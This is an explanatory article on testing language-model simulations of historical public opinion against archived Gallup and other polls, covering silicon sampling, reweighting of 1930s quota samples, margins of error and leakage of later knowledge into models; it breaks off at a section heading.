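# Testing language-model simulations of past public opinion against archived polls

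## Simulated respondents, old polls and the question between them

A large language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. Given a description of a person and a survey question, it will produce an answer that such a person might give. A model used in this way is a simulated respondent. Social scientists have experimented with simulated respondents since the early 2020s, mostly as substitutes for people they could also have surveyed. Some psychologists and historians now want to extend the method to people nobody can survey, such as the Americans of 1936 or the Londoners of 1850. For most of the past, researchers can't check whether the answers are accurate. But archives have kept the wording and results of many surveys since 1935, when the Gallup Poll began in the United States, so researchers can often put the same question to a model and compare the results.

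### One question from 1936

In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman "earning money in business or industry" if she had a husband capable of supporting her. Eighteen percent approved and 72 percent disapproved.

Suppose a researcher tells a model that the year is 1936, asks the question and gets the answer "disapprove". The model has identified the majority view, but anyone who has read a few old novels could do the same. If the model instead puts approval at 18 percent, the answer is more precise but may be weaker evidence that it can simulate past opinion. The figure appears on Gallup's website and in YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today*, so a model trained on the web may have memorised it. This is one form of leakage, meaning that the poll result, or other information from after the simulated date, has reached the model.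 A model could also get the percentages wrong but reproduce reasoning from the period, such as that a working wife takes a job from another family's breadwinner, which PBS's *Women at Work* describes as a common view of the time.

Published records of the poll differ slightly, which limits how precisely a model can be scored against it. The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore*, a selection from Gallup's collected results in an Iowa history magazine, gives a shorter wording of the question and a split of 18 to 82. Leaving out people without an opinion does not explain the difference, since that would turn 18 and 72 into 20 and 80.

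### Building a silicon sample

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far. A researcher can therefore simulate a respondent by writing a short first-person backstory, such as "I am 52, I am a Baptist, I live in Ohio, I think of myself as a Republican," followed by the survey question. The researcher then records the model's answer or, where the software allows it, the probability of each permitted answer.

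A heap of such respondents is not yet a sample of anything. Political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University supplied the missing step in 2023, in experiments with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model without a backstory answers for a skewed and unknown mixture of writers. The team therefore took its backstories from real people, the participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, and created one simulated respondent for each of them. They called the method silicon sampling. With V for an answer and B for a backstory, it amounts to

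P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

In silicon sampling, the survey supplies P(B), how common each kind of person is, and the model supplies P(V | B), how that kind of person answers. The method corrects P(B) but does not change P(V | B). For a past public, both terms must fit the period. A simulation of 1936, for example, requires the researcher to know who was alive that year and the model to answer as a 52-year-old Baptist would have answered then.

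P(V | B) requires what the team calls algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people. The team set four criteria for it. The "social science Turing test" requires that readers cannot tell generated answers from human ones. Backward continuity means that a reader can infer the main facts of the backstory from the answer. Forward continuity means that the answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content. Pattern correspondence, the most demanding, requires the answers to show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour that human data show. The team set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across data sets, measures and groups.

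GPT-3 did well by these criteria. It produced lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a pool of 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists. They thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a test of pattern correspondence, GPT-3 received a participant's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and predicted the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of items, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from that in the human data by 0.026 on average.

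The voting study is the closest to polling. GPT-3 was given up to ten facts about each ANES participant and completed a sentence about how that person had voted. The correlation with the participants' reported votes was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. Some of this success was easy to achieve, because those facts included party identification and ideology, and anyone who knows that an American identifies as a Republican can usually guess their vote. The match was poor among people who leaned to neither party, whose votes couldn't be guessed this way, and it was worst in 2020.

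GPT-3 is now many generations old, so these figures can't be used to judge current models. The vocabulary is still in use, and the team's suggestion that silicon samples could be useful even where no human data exist is still current.

### Asking the dead

The dead are the extreme case of missing human data because researchers can no longer survey them. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on a past society's writings and giving them the surveys and experiments that psychologists use on living people. The resulting "faux individuals" would stand in for the people of that society. In passages reproduced in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, they imagine comparing how readily Vikings, Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, or exploring what ancient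 Persians thought about gender roles.

In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Varnum said that his field currently infers past values from marriage and crime records, or from the words in old books. He wants the kind of data that living participants give. Among other things, he hopes to learn whether psychological traits found on every continent today also existed centuries ago, which would strengthen the case that they belong to human nature. He was encouraged by an attempt to repeat 70 large survey experiments with simulated participants, whose results correlated at about 0.9 with the human ones. Those participants were modern, though, and at the time of the interview Varnum knew of nobody who had given a modern survey to a model of historical text.

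Historians have a related reason to simulate respondents. They already use language models to measure what documents contain; Broadstreet's *History LLMs* mentions work by Cummins and Noble that extracts religious language from British wills written between 1300 and 1850. But a will covers only the questions its writer had in mind. Living witnesses can answer new questions, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything that has happened since affects how they remember the past. A simulated respondent would answer new questions without drawing on knowledge of later events.

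A historical language model may not show what people in the past thought. Varnum and colleagues conceded from the start that elites wrote most of what survives. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* goes further and argues that these models capture the structure of surviving archives but do not simulate past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, discourse and populations, and asks which a given model can support. Yakura and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about using such models to study living people, likewise deny that talking to one establishes what a historical population believed.

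These are good reasons to expect failure, but they do not prove it. A skewed archive could still yield roughly the right percentages on some questions, and comparing them with a poll can show whether it does. But polls go back only about ninety years. Varnum expects researchers to begin by looking back 100 or 150 years, and even 100 years ago is about a decade before the first Gallup polls. If a model did well against polls from 1936, that would make its simulation of the 1920s somewhat more credible, but it would be much weaker support for a simulation of the Vikings.

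### Dated prompts, old text and survey records

The easiest way to simulate a respondent from 1936 is to tell a present-day model that it is 1936. Such models write fluently, follow instructions and accept any backstory, but they were also trained on text about later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that a model trained in the present may import present-day knowledge, assumptions and norms into the past, however careful the prompt. An instruction to forget gives the model more text to condition on but doesn't remove its knowledge of what came later.

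A period-bounded model avoids the problem because its makers train it only on text written before a stated date. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. If no later text got into its training data, it cannot have memorised a poll from 1936. Yakura and colleagues have asked it the question about working wives, rewritten as a sentence to complete.

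*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were the best at assigning high probability to authentic period answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing answers. A survey simulation can use either the probabilities a model assigns to answers or the answers it writes, and that choice may determine which model looks better.

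The boundary also creates a mismatch between the dates of the training text and the polls. Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women* reports that George Gallup suspected the Depression held approval down in 1936, when wives were competing with men for scarce jobs. Training text that stops before 1930 covers almost none of the Depression. If a model trained on it puts approval at 30 percent, that estimate may be wrong for 1936 but right for 1928, and there is no poll from 1928 to check it against.

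The remaining approach is to fine-tune a model on survey records, which means training an existing model further on real answers, each paired with its question, its year and sometimes a description of the person who gave it. The same idea has worked with psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* describes Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 of them. With surveys, the usual aim is retrodiction, which means estimating the answer for a year in which nobody asked the question. Because the model learns public opinion from polls, this approach doesn't depend on books and newspapers having recorded it. But most of history has no polls to train on, and a poll used in training can no longer serve as an independent test of the model.

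### One person, a whole public, and change

A simulation can estimate one person's answer, the answer distribution of a population (the share choosing each option), or the change in that distribution between two dates. People who report that a model "simulates public opinion" do not always say which they mean, and a model can easily be accurate on one of these and inaccurate on another.

The most impressive result for individuals comes from Park and colleagues (*The AI interviewer* also summarises their work). They interviewed over 1,000 people and made a simulated respondent from each interview. The simulated respondents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, matched the participants' answers nearly as reliably as the participants' own answers did two weeks later. Nobody can interview the public of 1936, so a simulation of that year has to rely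 on much less detailed backstories.

When backstories are thin, a model that matches individuals better can match the distribution worse. Among the 1936 respondents, 18 percent approved, 72 percent disapproved and 10 percent did neither. A model that answers "disapprove" for everyone agrees with 72 percent of them but puts approval at zero. This is the extreme case of homogeneity, in which simulated respondents vary less than the people they represent. A model that draws each answer at random from the true shares reproduces the distribution but agrees with individuals only 56 percent of the time (0.18² + 0.72² + 0.10²). A researcher who scores individual agreement will therefore prefer the first model, despite its wrong distribution.

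A model's error on each poll doesn't show how well it predicts the change between them. By 1969 approval had risen from 18 to 55 percent, a gain of 37 points. A model that predicts 33 and then 70 percent is 15 points too high both times but gets the change exactly right. If it predicts 24 and then 49 percent, it is only six points too low each time, an error many pollsters would accept, but it predicts a gain of just 25 points. Its magnitude ratio, the change it predicts divided by the change the surveys recorded, is about 0.68.

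The GPT-3 voting study contains a real example. The middle columns give the average Republican share of the presidential vote.

| Election | ANES participants | GPT-3 silicon sample | Correlation across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

The simulated Republican share is within six points of the participants' share in every year, and the individual correlations are high and rising. Yet between 2016 and 2020 the Republican share fell by 6.5 points among the participants and rose by 4 in the silicon sample, even though the individual correlation was highest in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, and the 2020 backstories lacked two of the usual ten facts, which may partly explain the error. The correlation did not reveal it because it measures how well the model distinguishes Republican voters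 from Democratic ones, and a shift of the whole electorate can leave that ordering intact.

Longer spans are harder because a question's wording or the situation it describes can change. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives* (2017) combines polls from 1936 to 1998 into one series and warns that the wording varies slightly among the surveys up to 1970. Even when the wording stays the same, the situation may not. PBS observes that early in the twentieth century a husband's wage was ordinarily enough to keep a family at the standard of its class, but by the end of the century it ordinarily was not, except in the top professions.

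The differences between groups also change over time. In 1969, Gallup found people in their twenties more supportive of working wives than older people were. In YouGov's recent poll, 94 percent of Americans aged 65 and over approve, compared with 85 percent of those under 30. A model that has learned only that older people are more traditional than younger people will predict the direction of the age gap correctly for 1969 but reverse it for the recent poll.

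## Preparing archived polls as the standard of comparison

The published figure of 18 percent is enough to check a model's overall estimate for 1936. To check an age gap, or to build a silicon sample from the people Gallup interviewed, a researcher needs the individual answers, which survive for fewer polls than the totals do.

### What the archives hold

The Roper Center at Cornell University is the main archive of American polls. It holds more than 780,000 questions from US surveys since 1935 and more than 24,000 complete datasets, according to CoreTrustSeal's certification report, *Roper Center for Public Opinion Research* (2021). Its question database, iPOLL, gives each question's full wording, the percentage for each answer, the dates, the polling method and a description of the sample, according to a University of Wisconsin–La Crosse guide. The datasets contain each respondent's answers.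 According to William & Mary Libraries' *Polling Data*, more than 2,800 Gallup polls may be available as datasets.

| Collection | Period | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup's published volumes | 1935–1971 | Totals only |
| Gallup polls at the Roper Center | From 1935 | Totals from 1935, individual answers from 1936 |
| Roper's polls for *Fortune* magazine | From 1935 | Individual answers from 1938 |
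| American National Election Studies | First full-scale study in 1952 | Individual answers |
| General Social Survey (GSS) | From 1972 | Individual answers |
| International Social Survey Programme | From 1985 | Individual answers, many countries |
| World Values Survey | From 1981 | Individual answers, many countries |

According to the University of Delaware Library, the earliest poll datasets are in column binary, once the standard format for survey research, and researchers must convert even the later text files before using them. Political scientists led by Adam Berinsky and Eric Schickler also found miscoded answers in the early datasets, and codebooks that lacked the codes for occupation or education. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, a 2011 paper by Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, describes corrected files for over 400 polls from 1936 to 1945. Schickler's page *Historical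 Public Opinion* directs users to the files in the Roper archive.

Even a single percentage is worth checking against these records, because secondary reports disagree. SSRIC, a social-science teaching site, reports that 75 percent of registered voters disapproved of working wives in 1938, while PBS gives 78 percent for the same year. A model that answered 78 would match the PBS figure but miss the SSRIC figure by three points.

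### Whom the early pollsters interviewed

Until about 1950, American pollsters chose their respondents by quota. The central office picked the places and told each interviewer how many people of each type to find. The American Historical Association's pamphlet for soldiers, *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), lists standard of living, sex and age among the characteristics used to set the quotas. Within those limits, the interviewer could talk to anyone.

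Gallup wanted to predict elections, so he based each group's share of the sample on the votes it usually cast rather than its share of the population. Women, Southerners and African Americans voted at low rates, so he deliberately under-sampled them. Many black Southerners didn't vote because their states kept them from voting. Berinsky and colleagues compare Gallup's December 1940 poll with that year's census.

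| Group | Share of adults, 1940 census | Share of Gallup sample, December 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 33% |
| African Americans | 9% | 3% |
| Southerners | 25% | 12% |

The poll on working wives comes from the same period. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) cites Daniel Robinson's research showing that women made up 34 percent of respondents and African Americans 1.9 percent in 21 Gallup surveys from 1936 and 1937. Roper's surveys for *Fortune* regularly covered all adults, so two polls from the same month may describe different publics.

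Other distortions were accidental. Interviewers preferred safe neighbourhoods and approachable people, and they had no quota for education. About 11 percent of adults in 1940 had attended college, but almost 30 percent of a typical Gallup sample had. To fill the quotas they did have, interviewers guessed a person's class from the house, clothes and possessions such as a refrigerator, because asking about income seemed too intrusive.

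In 1948 the major pollsters forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. This error helped push them from quota sampling to probability sampling, in which chance decides whom to interview and every person has a known probability of selection. The change was essentially complete by 1952. Quotas may be less to blame for the 1948 error than is usually thought, since an inquiry at the time put more weight on voters who changed their minds after the last polls.

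### Reweighting the old samples

If a sample has too few women, a researcher can count each woman's answer more heavily. The weight for a group is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the December 1940 poll that is 50/33, or about 1.5, for a woman and 50/67, or about 0.75, for a man. Berinsky and colleagues applied the same idea to smaller cells, such as Southern women with a high-school education, using the 1940 census for the population shares. The weighted result is

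population estimate = Σ (cell's share of the population × share of the cell giving the answer), summed over all cells.

This is the same calculation as silicon sampling, but with real respondents in place of a model. It has the same weakness because it can't change how the people in each cell answered. If interviewers spoke only to the more approachable Southern women, those women's answers now represent all Southern women and carry more weight than before.

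The effect of the weights depends on the question. They raise the share of Americans calling themselves Democrats by an average of four points, mainly because the polls underrepresented Southerners, who were mostly Democrats. They never change support for having every able-bodied man serve in the armed forces by more than half a point. The polls also underrepresented women, who tended to oppose intervention, while Southerners tended to favour it, so the two errors roughly cancelled.

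A later project extended the weights to 1952. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, estimated how many Americans belonged to each of 27,648 demographic types in every year from 1930 to 1960. The types are defined by state, farm or city residence, sex, age, race, education, occupation and whether the household had a telephone. Yearly estimates matter because the country was changing quickly. The share of adults with no more than a grade-school education fell from 60 percent in 1936 to 45 percent in 1952. The estimates also provide much of the demographic information needed to build a silicon sample for 1936.

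The team checked its weights against facts that it had not used to build them. The table shows averages across many polls.

| Measure | Unweighted polls | Weighted polls | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned a car | 54.6% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| Had attended high school | 65.8% | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| Had attended college | 23.0% | 20.4% | 12.4% |
| Voted in the last presidential election | 78.5% | 75.3% | 56.4% |
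| Republican share of the presidential vote | 52.3% | 49.2% | 48.4% |

On the Republican vote the weights remove most of the error. A model that put the Republican share at 48.4 percent would look almost four points too low against the unweighted polls, although it would match the elections exactly. On education the weights do much less. These are the weights that the team could apply to nearly all Gallup polls, and they do not use education, because Gallup's polls recorded it only from 1943. A second set does use it and reduces the class bias further, but it covers only about half of the Gallup polls. (Some of the turnout gap has nothing to do with sampling. People say they voted when they did not, and they do so in modern random samples as well.)

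Weighting can also change the historical record that a model is tested against. Norpoth, Sidman and Suong used unweighted polls and concluded that Republicans overtook Democrats in party identification in the mid-1940s, and that the Democrats' lasting lead began only around 1948. With weights, the Democratic share of people who identified with either major party is usually three to six points higher, and the Democrats lead throughout the period from 1937 to 1953. Both series rise and fall in much the same way, so changes over time are generally safer to test against than levels. They are less safe where the makeup of the sample changed. Gallup had begun to interview equal numbers of men and women by the mid-1940s, which could shift the unweighted totals on any question where the sexes disagreed, even if nobody changed their mind.

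The effect of the missing women on the working-wives question is easy to bound. If women made up 34 percent of the sample and their approval was ten points higher than men's, weighting them to half the population would raise overall approval from 18 to 19.6 percent. Also correcting for region, race and education could raise or lower that figure.

### Matching the question, the answers and the people

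Once the researcher has a usable file, the remaining choices concern whether the model and the public are answering the same thing.

The first thing to check in an archived poll is the question's wording. In 1977 the General Social Survey (GSS) included a version of the working-wives question that began "If there is a limited number of jobs". According to the GSS's *feworkif* record, 543 people approved and 953 disapproved, the latter being 62 percent of those interviewed. Without that clause, disapproval was 34 percent in 1972 and 24 percent in 1982, according to SSRIC. The clause about scarce jobs thus raised disapproval by roughly 30 points, nearly as much as the 37 points that approval gained between 1936 and 1969. The result fits George Gallup's suspicion that the Depression had held approval down.

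Published trend lines can also conceal smaller differences in question wording. Gallup reports that willingness to vote for a woman as president was 33 percent in 1937 and 48 percent in 1949. In 1937 the pollsters asked whether people would vote for a woman "if she were qualified in every other respect", which treats being a woman as a defect. By 1949 the question referred to "a generally well-qualified person for president who happened to be a woman". Gallup prints both wordings in a table but, in its account of the trend, attributes the later one to 1937. Some of the 15-point rise may be due to the change in wording. By contrast, the GSS kept Gallup's 1936 question on working wives almost unchanged. In the GSS version, which Our World in Data reproduces, people are asked whether they "approve or disapprove", while Gallup had asked only whether they approved. This similarity makes the 1936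 poll and the GSS years unusually suitable for a test.

NORC's *GSS Codebook Appendix N* lists changes of wording within the GSS, including small ones such as the removal of "(35 hours or more)" from an employment question after 1972. A model should get the wording used in the year it is simulating. Rewriting a question to suit a model can also make its answers harder to compare with the poll. Yakura and colleagues turned their poll items into sentences that a model completes with good, bad or neither. This format suits a model trained only to continue text, but the answers no longer correspond to the percentages who approved and disapproved.

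Polls on the same topic can offer different answer options. In 1993 Gallup asked whether society is generally better off when men pursue achievement outside the home and women look after the household, and people could agree or disagree "strongly" or "moderately". The General Social Survey's *fefam* item is nearly the same statement, but its milder options are plain "agree" and "disagree". Someone unwilling to agree "strongly" might pick either milder option, but the two surveys wouldn't necessarily produce the same split. A researcher can merge both scales into agree and disagree, which loses the difference in strength, or leave the pair out. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, takes the stricter approach. It keeps only questions with the same ordered scale in at least two survey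 waves and at least 500 respondents per country and wave, which leaves 408 questions across 72 countries.

They also removed "don't know" answers, which is common and often harmless. In the polls on working wives, removing them raises approval from 18 to 20 percent in 1936 and from 55 to 58 percent in 1969, so the increase between those years only changes from 37 to 38 points. But when Gallup asked in 1945 about having a capable woman in the president's Cabinet, 38 percent approved, 48 percent disapproved and 14 percent were mixed or had no opinion. Dropping that last group raises approval to 44 percent. The model should have the same answer options as the poll figures, and if those include "don't know," researchers can also test how often the model chooses it.

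Interview mode is harder to reproduce. In the 1930s most respondents spoke to a stranger face to face, often at home. Telephone polls became common by the 1970s, and the GSS records now include a code for questions "skipped on web". People may admit things online that they would not tell an interviewer in person. The interviewer's background can matter too. In 1942 the psychologist Daniel Katz sent out white-collar and working-class interviewers with identical instructions, and working people gave the two groups markedly different answers about labour and the war. A prompt can mention the interviewer, but no archive holds a second version of the 1936 poll, taken without one, for comparison.

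Researchers using modern surveys can usually apply the weights the survey organisation supplies, as Saha and colleagues did. For a series that begins in the 1930s, they have to choose between using the best weights for each poll and weighting every poll the same way. Caughey and colleagues recommend consistent weighting for comparisons over time, because a change in weights could otherwise be mistaken for a change in opinion.

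The remaining issue is which population the poll represents. Many polls before 1950 contain no black Southerners, and two-thirds of African Americans lived in the former Confederacy in 1936. Weighting such a poll to represent all adults makes black respondents from elsewhere stand in for them. The team's alternative is to weight the poll to all adults except black Southerners and to state that exclusion. A silicon sample has to cover the same population as the weighted poll. Otherwise the researcher will compare a simulation of the whole country with a poll of part of it, and may count a correct answer about the missing people as an error.

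### How close a model can get

Even a perfect random poll differs from the population by chance. If the true share is p and a poll interviews n people at random, then 95 polls in 100 will land within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of it. With 1,000 people and an even split, this margin is 0.031, or about ±3.1 points. For a share of 18 percent it is ±2.4. The difference between two independent polls contains the chance errors of both, and such errors combine as squares, so the margin grows by a factor of √2, to about ±4.4 points. Most national surveys do somewhat worse than this, because they interview people in clusters and then weight the answers.

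On evenly split questions, a model that gave the true national percentage would still miss a poll of 1,000 people by about 1.3 points on average. A second poll of the same size would miss the first by about 1.8 points, because both polls have sampling error. A simulation should therefore not be required to match a poll more closely than a second poll would. A silicon sample of 1,000 randomly drawn answers has the same sampling error as the second poll. A model that states percentages directly can do slightly better, but if its average error over many such questions fell well below 1.3 points, knowledge of public opinion could not explain it, and the model probably had access to the poll results.

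Sampling error also affects estimates of change. Saha and colleagues call a shift "moderate" when it exceeds 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1, or three percentage points on a question with two answers. With 500 respondents in each wave, their minimum, chance alone can produce a difference of about six points, so a model that predicted no change might be right even when the polls show a moderate shift.

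Researchers can also measure the noise directly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) splits each survey into random halves and scores a sample from one half against the other, as if those respondents were the simulation. The resulting error is the "human floor". *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of resamples from the European Social Survey and reports only the model error that exceeds the difference between the paired resamples. Its best method closed between 81 and 86 percent of the gap between an untrained model and this reference, depending on the measure. That percentage is more informative than the raw error. Repeated questions provide a third check. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average answers to 44 questions asked in both 2025 and 2026 had a rank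 correlation of 0.98 between the two years, so a model whose ranking of the questions has a correlation of 0.80 with the survey's has plenty of room to improve.

None of these methods works properly for a poll from 1936. Calculating a margin of error requires each person's probability of selection, which is unknown under quota sampling. A larger sample doesn't correct the bias of interviewers who avoid poor streets. The magazine *Literary Digest* polled millions of people by post in 1936 and still wrongly predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* concludes that most of Roosevelt's supporters had not returned the magazine's ballots. Splitting a quota sample in half doesn't reveal bias either. Both halves of Gallup's December 1940 poll, for example, would have too few women and still agree closely.

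Berinsky and colleagues say they know too little about how the early polls chose people to report reliable standard errors. They suggest estimating the noise from facts that should barely change between polls, such as telephone ownership. Until someone does that for a given poll, the sampling formula gives only a lower bound on its error. The validation table suggests how much to add, because the unweighted polls overstated the Republican vote by about four points even after averaging had removed most of the chance error. A model that put approval of working wives at 21 percent in 1936 would be hard to fault, but an estimate of 35 percent would almost certainly be wrong.

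Modern polls also have this problem. Gallup's response rate fell from 28 percent in 1997 to 7 percent in 2017, so a recent random sample also depends on weights to correct for the people who did not answer. But recent pollsters know much more about whom they missed than earlier pollsters did.

### Responses and opinions

Some scholars would object that archived polls are the wrong standard of comparison. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that "public opinion" refers both to people's beliefs and to the responses that imperfect instruments elicit from them. A poll records only the responses, and the 1977 wording and Katz's interviewers show how much these can change while the underlying beliefs presumably do not. On this view, a model that matches Gallup's results reproduces poll responses, which may differ from what people believed.

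The objection is right about what a match can prove, but the test is still useful. A simulated respondent answers a survey question, so the fair comparison is with the answers people gave to that question. Researchers can also test whether the simulation responds to changes in wording. A model that simulates Americans of 1977 should produce far more disapproving answers when the question mentions scarce jobs. If it gives the same percentages for both versions, it has failed, even if it matches the poll on one of them.

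The responses also reflect more than the questionnaire. Support for having every able-bodied man serve in the armed forces doubled between 1939 and early 1941. Pollsters asked 23 times in 1940 and 1941 whether helping England mattered more than staying out of the war, and the share choosing help for England rose as political leaders came to agree on it. Repeating the same question could not have produced these trends by itself.

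Polls cannot reveal opinions that people kept from the interviewer. If many wives in 1936 privately wanted a job but told Gallup otherwise, a model that matches the 18 percent has reproduced only what they were willing to say. A model trained on their diaries might miss that figure by 20 points and score worse against the poll, even though it was closer to what they thought.

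## Keeping later knowledge and remembered results out of the model

Even a carefully weighted poll cannot test a model whose training data included the result. Leakage can come from memory of the published figure or from hindsight, meaning knowledge of what happened after the simulated date. The two need separate checks because they affect scores differently.

Memorised poll results make a model look more accurate than it is. A model that has memorised Gallup's figures for approval of working wives, 18 percent in 1936 and 55 percent in 1969, will have no error in either year and a magnitude ratio of exactly 1. It may still be useless for simulating answers to questions nobody asked in 1936, which is the reason to simulate respondents. If it has memorised only the 1936 figure and estimates 45 percent for 1969, its ratio of 0.73 is hard to interpret because it mixes a recalled number with an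 estimated one.

Hindsight can raise or lower a model's score. A model trained on text that reports Roosevelt's 1936 win could beat the *Literary Digest* poll without capturing how voters were thinking. But training on later accounts of women in wartime factories may make its simulated 1936 respondents too approving of working wives. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether hindsight affected the answers, and errors caused by hindsight may be mistaken for ignorance of the period.

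### Telling a present-day model to forget

The easiest way to keep later knowledge out is to tell the model to ignore it. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) did this in *LLM Survey Framework*, which extended a survey experiment on inflation expectations from ten waves, fielded between 2018 and 2023, to more than 50 waves going back to 1990. Their prompt gave the model a survey date and told it not to rely on anything that happened afterwards. To check that this worked, they asked the simulated respondents whether they knew of six major events. None of the respondents simulated for August 2001 knew of the September 11 attacks, while all of those simulated for October 2001 did.

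That is about the easiest test for such a prompt, because the question names what the model should pretend not to know. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran harder tests. They told three models that their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then asked 675 questions about facts that had since changed, 303 about words that had gained new meanings, and 689 about indirect consequences of later events. One question about indirect consequences set the cutoff at 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. A model without hindsight should answer 2020, the planned year, rather than 2021, when the games took place because of the pandemic. The instruction worked on average for 82.5 percent of the facts, 70.0 percent of the word meanings and only 19.2 percent of the indirect consequences.

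Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on the indirect questions. These are the success rates with the first of the team's two prompts:

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Indirect consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |

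Survey questions resemble the indirect ones. A question about working wives doesn't mention the Second World War, but the model's knowledge of the war may still affect its answer.

The low figures depend partly on the choice of questions. Gao and colleagues counted a changed answer as a success, so a model that answered "2020" both with and without the cutoff counted as a failure. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, removed such cases by keeping only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same instruction, GPT-4o then changed its answer on 57 percent of the indirect questions. Having it first restate its cutoff in one short sentence raised the rate to 77 percent, while asking it to think step by step lowered it to 29 percent. Even with the best prompt and a cutoff at or before the event, a Llama model wrongly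 answered yes about one time in ten when asked whether named wars, battles and other events had ever occurred.

All these tests check whether the model gives the answer appropriate to the earlier date. A poll simulation produces percentages, and later knowledge can shift a percentage without any visible sign. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with forecasts in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had been settled early enough for every model to have read the outcome, and others only after all the models' training data ended. If the instruction had worked perfectly, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap. It worked much better on business questions (91 percent) than on politics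 and geopolitics (33 percent), perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

The later questions might simply have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, but the two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data.

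Reading the models' written reasoning does not reveal the problem. About 98 percent or more of the reasoning texts contained no reference to later information, yet the advantage on already-settled questions remained. It was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067). This seems to contradict the table above because the two use different measures. A reasoning model may correctly identify the Tokyo question as being about the pandemic and switch its answer, while later information still influences the probabilities it gives. That influence on probabilities is more worrying for poll simulations.

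### Examples of old prose, and fine-tuning on it

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens found that showing GPT-4o period prose did not keep its own writing from looking modern. They gave it passages from books of 1905 to 1914, along with the date, and asked it to continue them. A second model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. These estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the authentic text and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's. More examples did not help. The divergence between the two sets of dates, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with twenty.

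Fine-tuning did, giving the smaller GPT-4o-mini a divergence of only 0.002 after training on about two thousand passages. GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. But an automated judge that only estimates dates can miss anachronistic ideas in old-fashioned sentences, so the team turned to human experts. They had the models answer questions based on 250 period passages about subjects people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus.

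The experts first rated answers one at a time. They found 48 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, 64 percent of GPT-4o's and 80 percent of those from the model fine-tuned on old prose, but they found the task hard and agreed only moderately. A second group saw four answers side by side and tried to pick the one written at the time. They chose correctly 56 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model's answer fooled them 30 percent of the time, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent.

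These results are at best suggestive for polls, because the word "disapprove" reads the same in 1914 and today, and no expert can tell from a simulated 30 percent whether it is anachronistic.

### Building a model without later text

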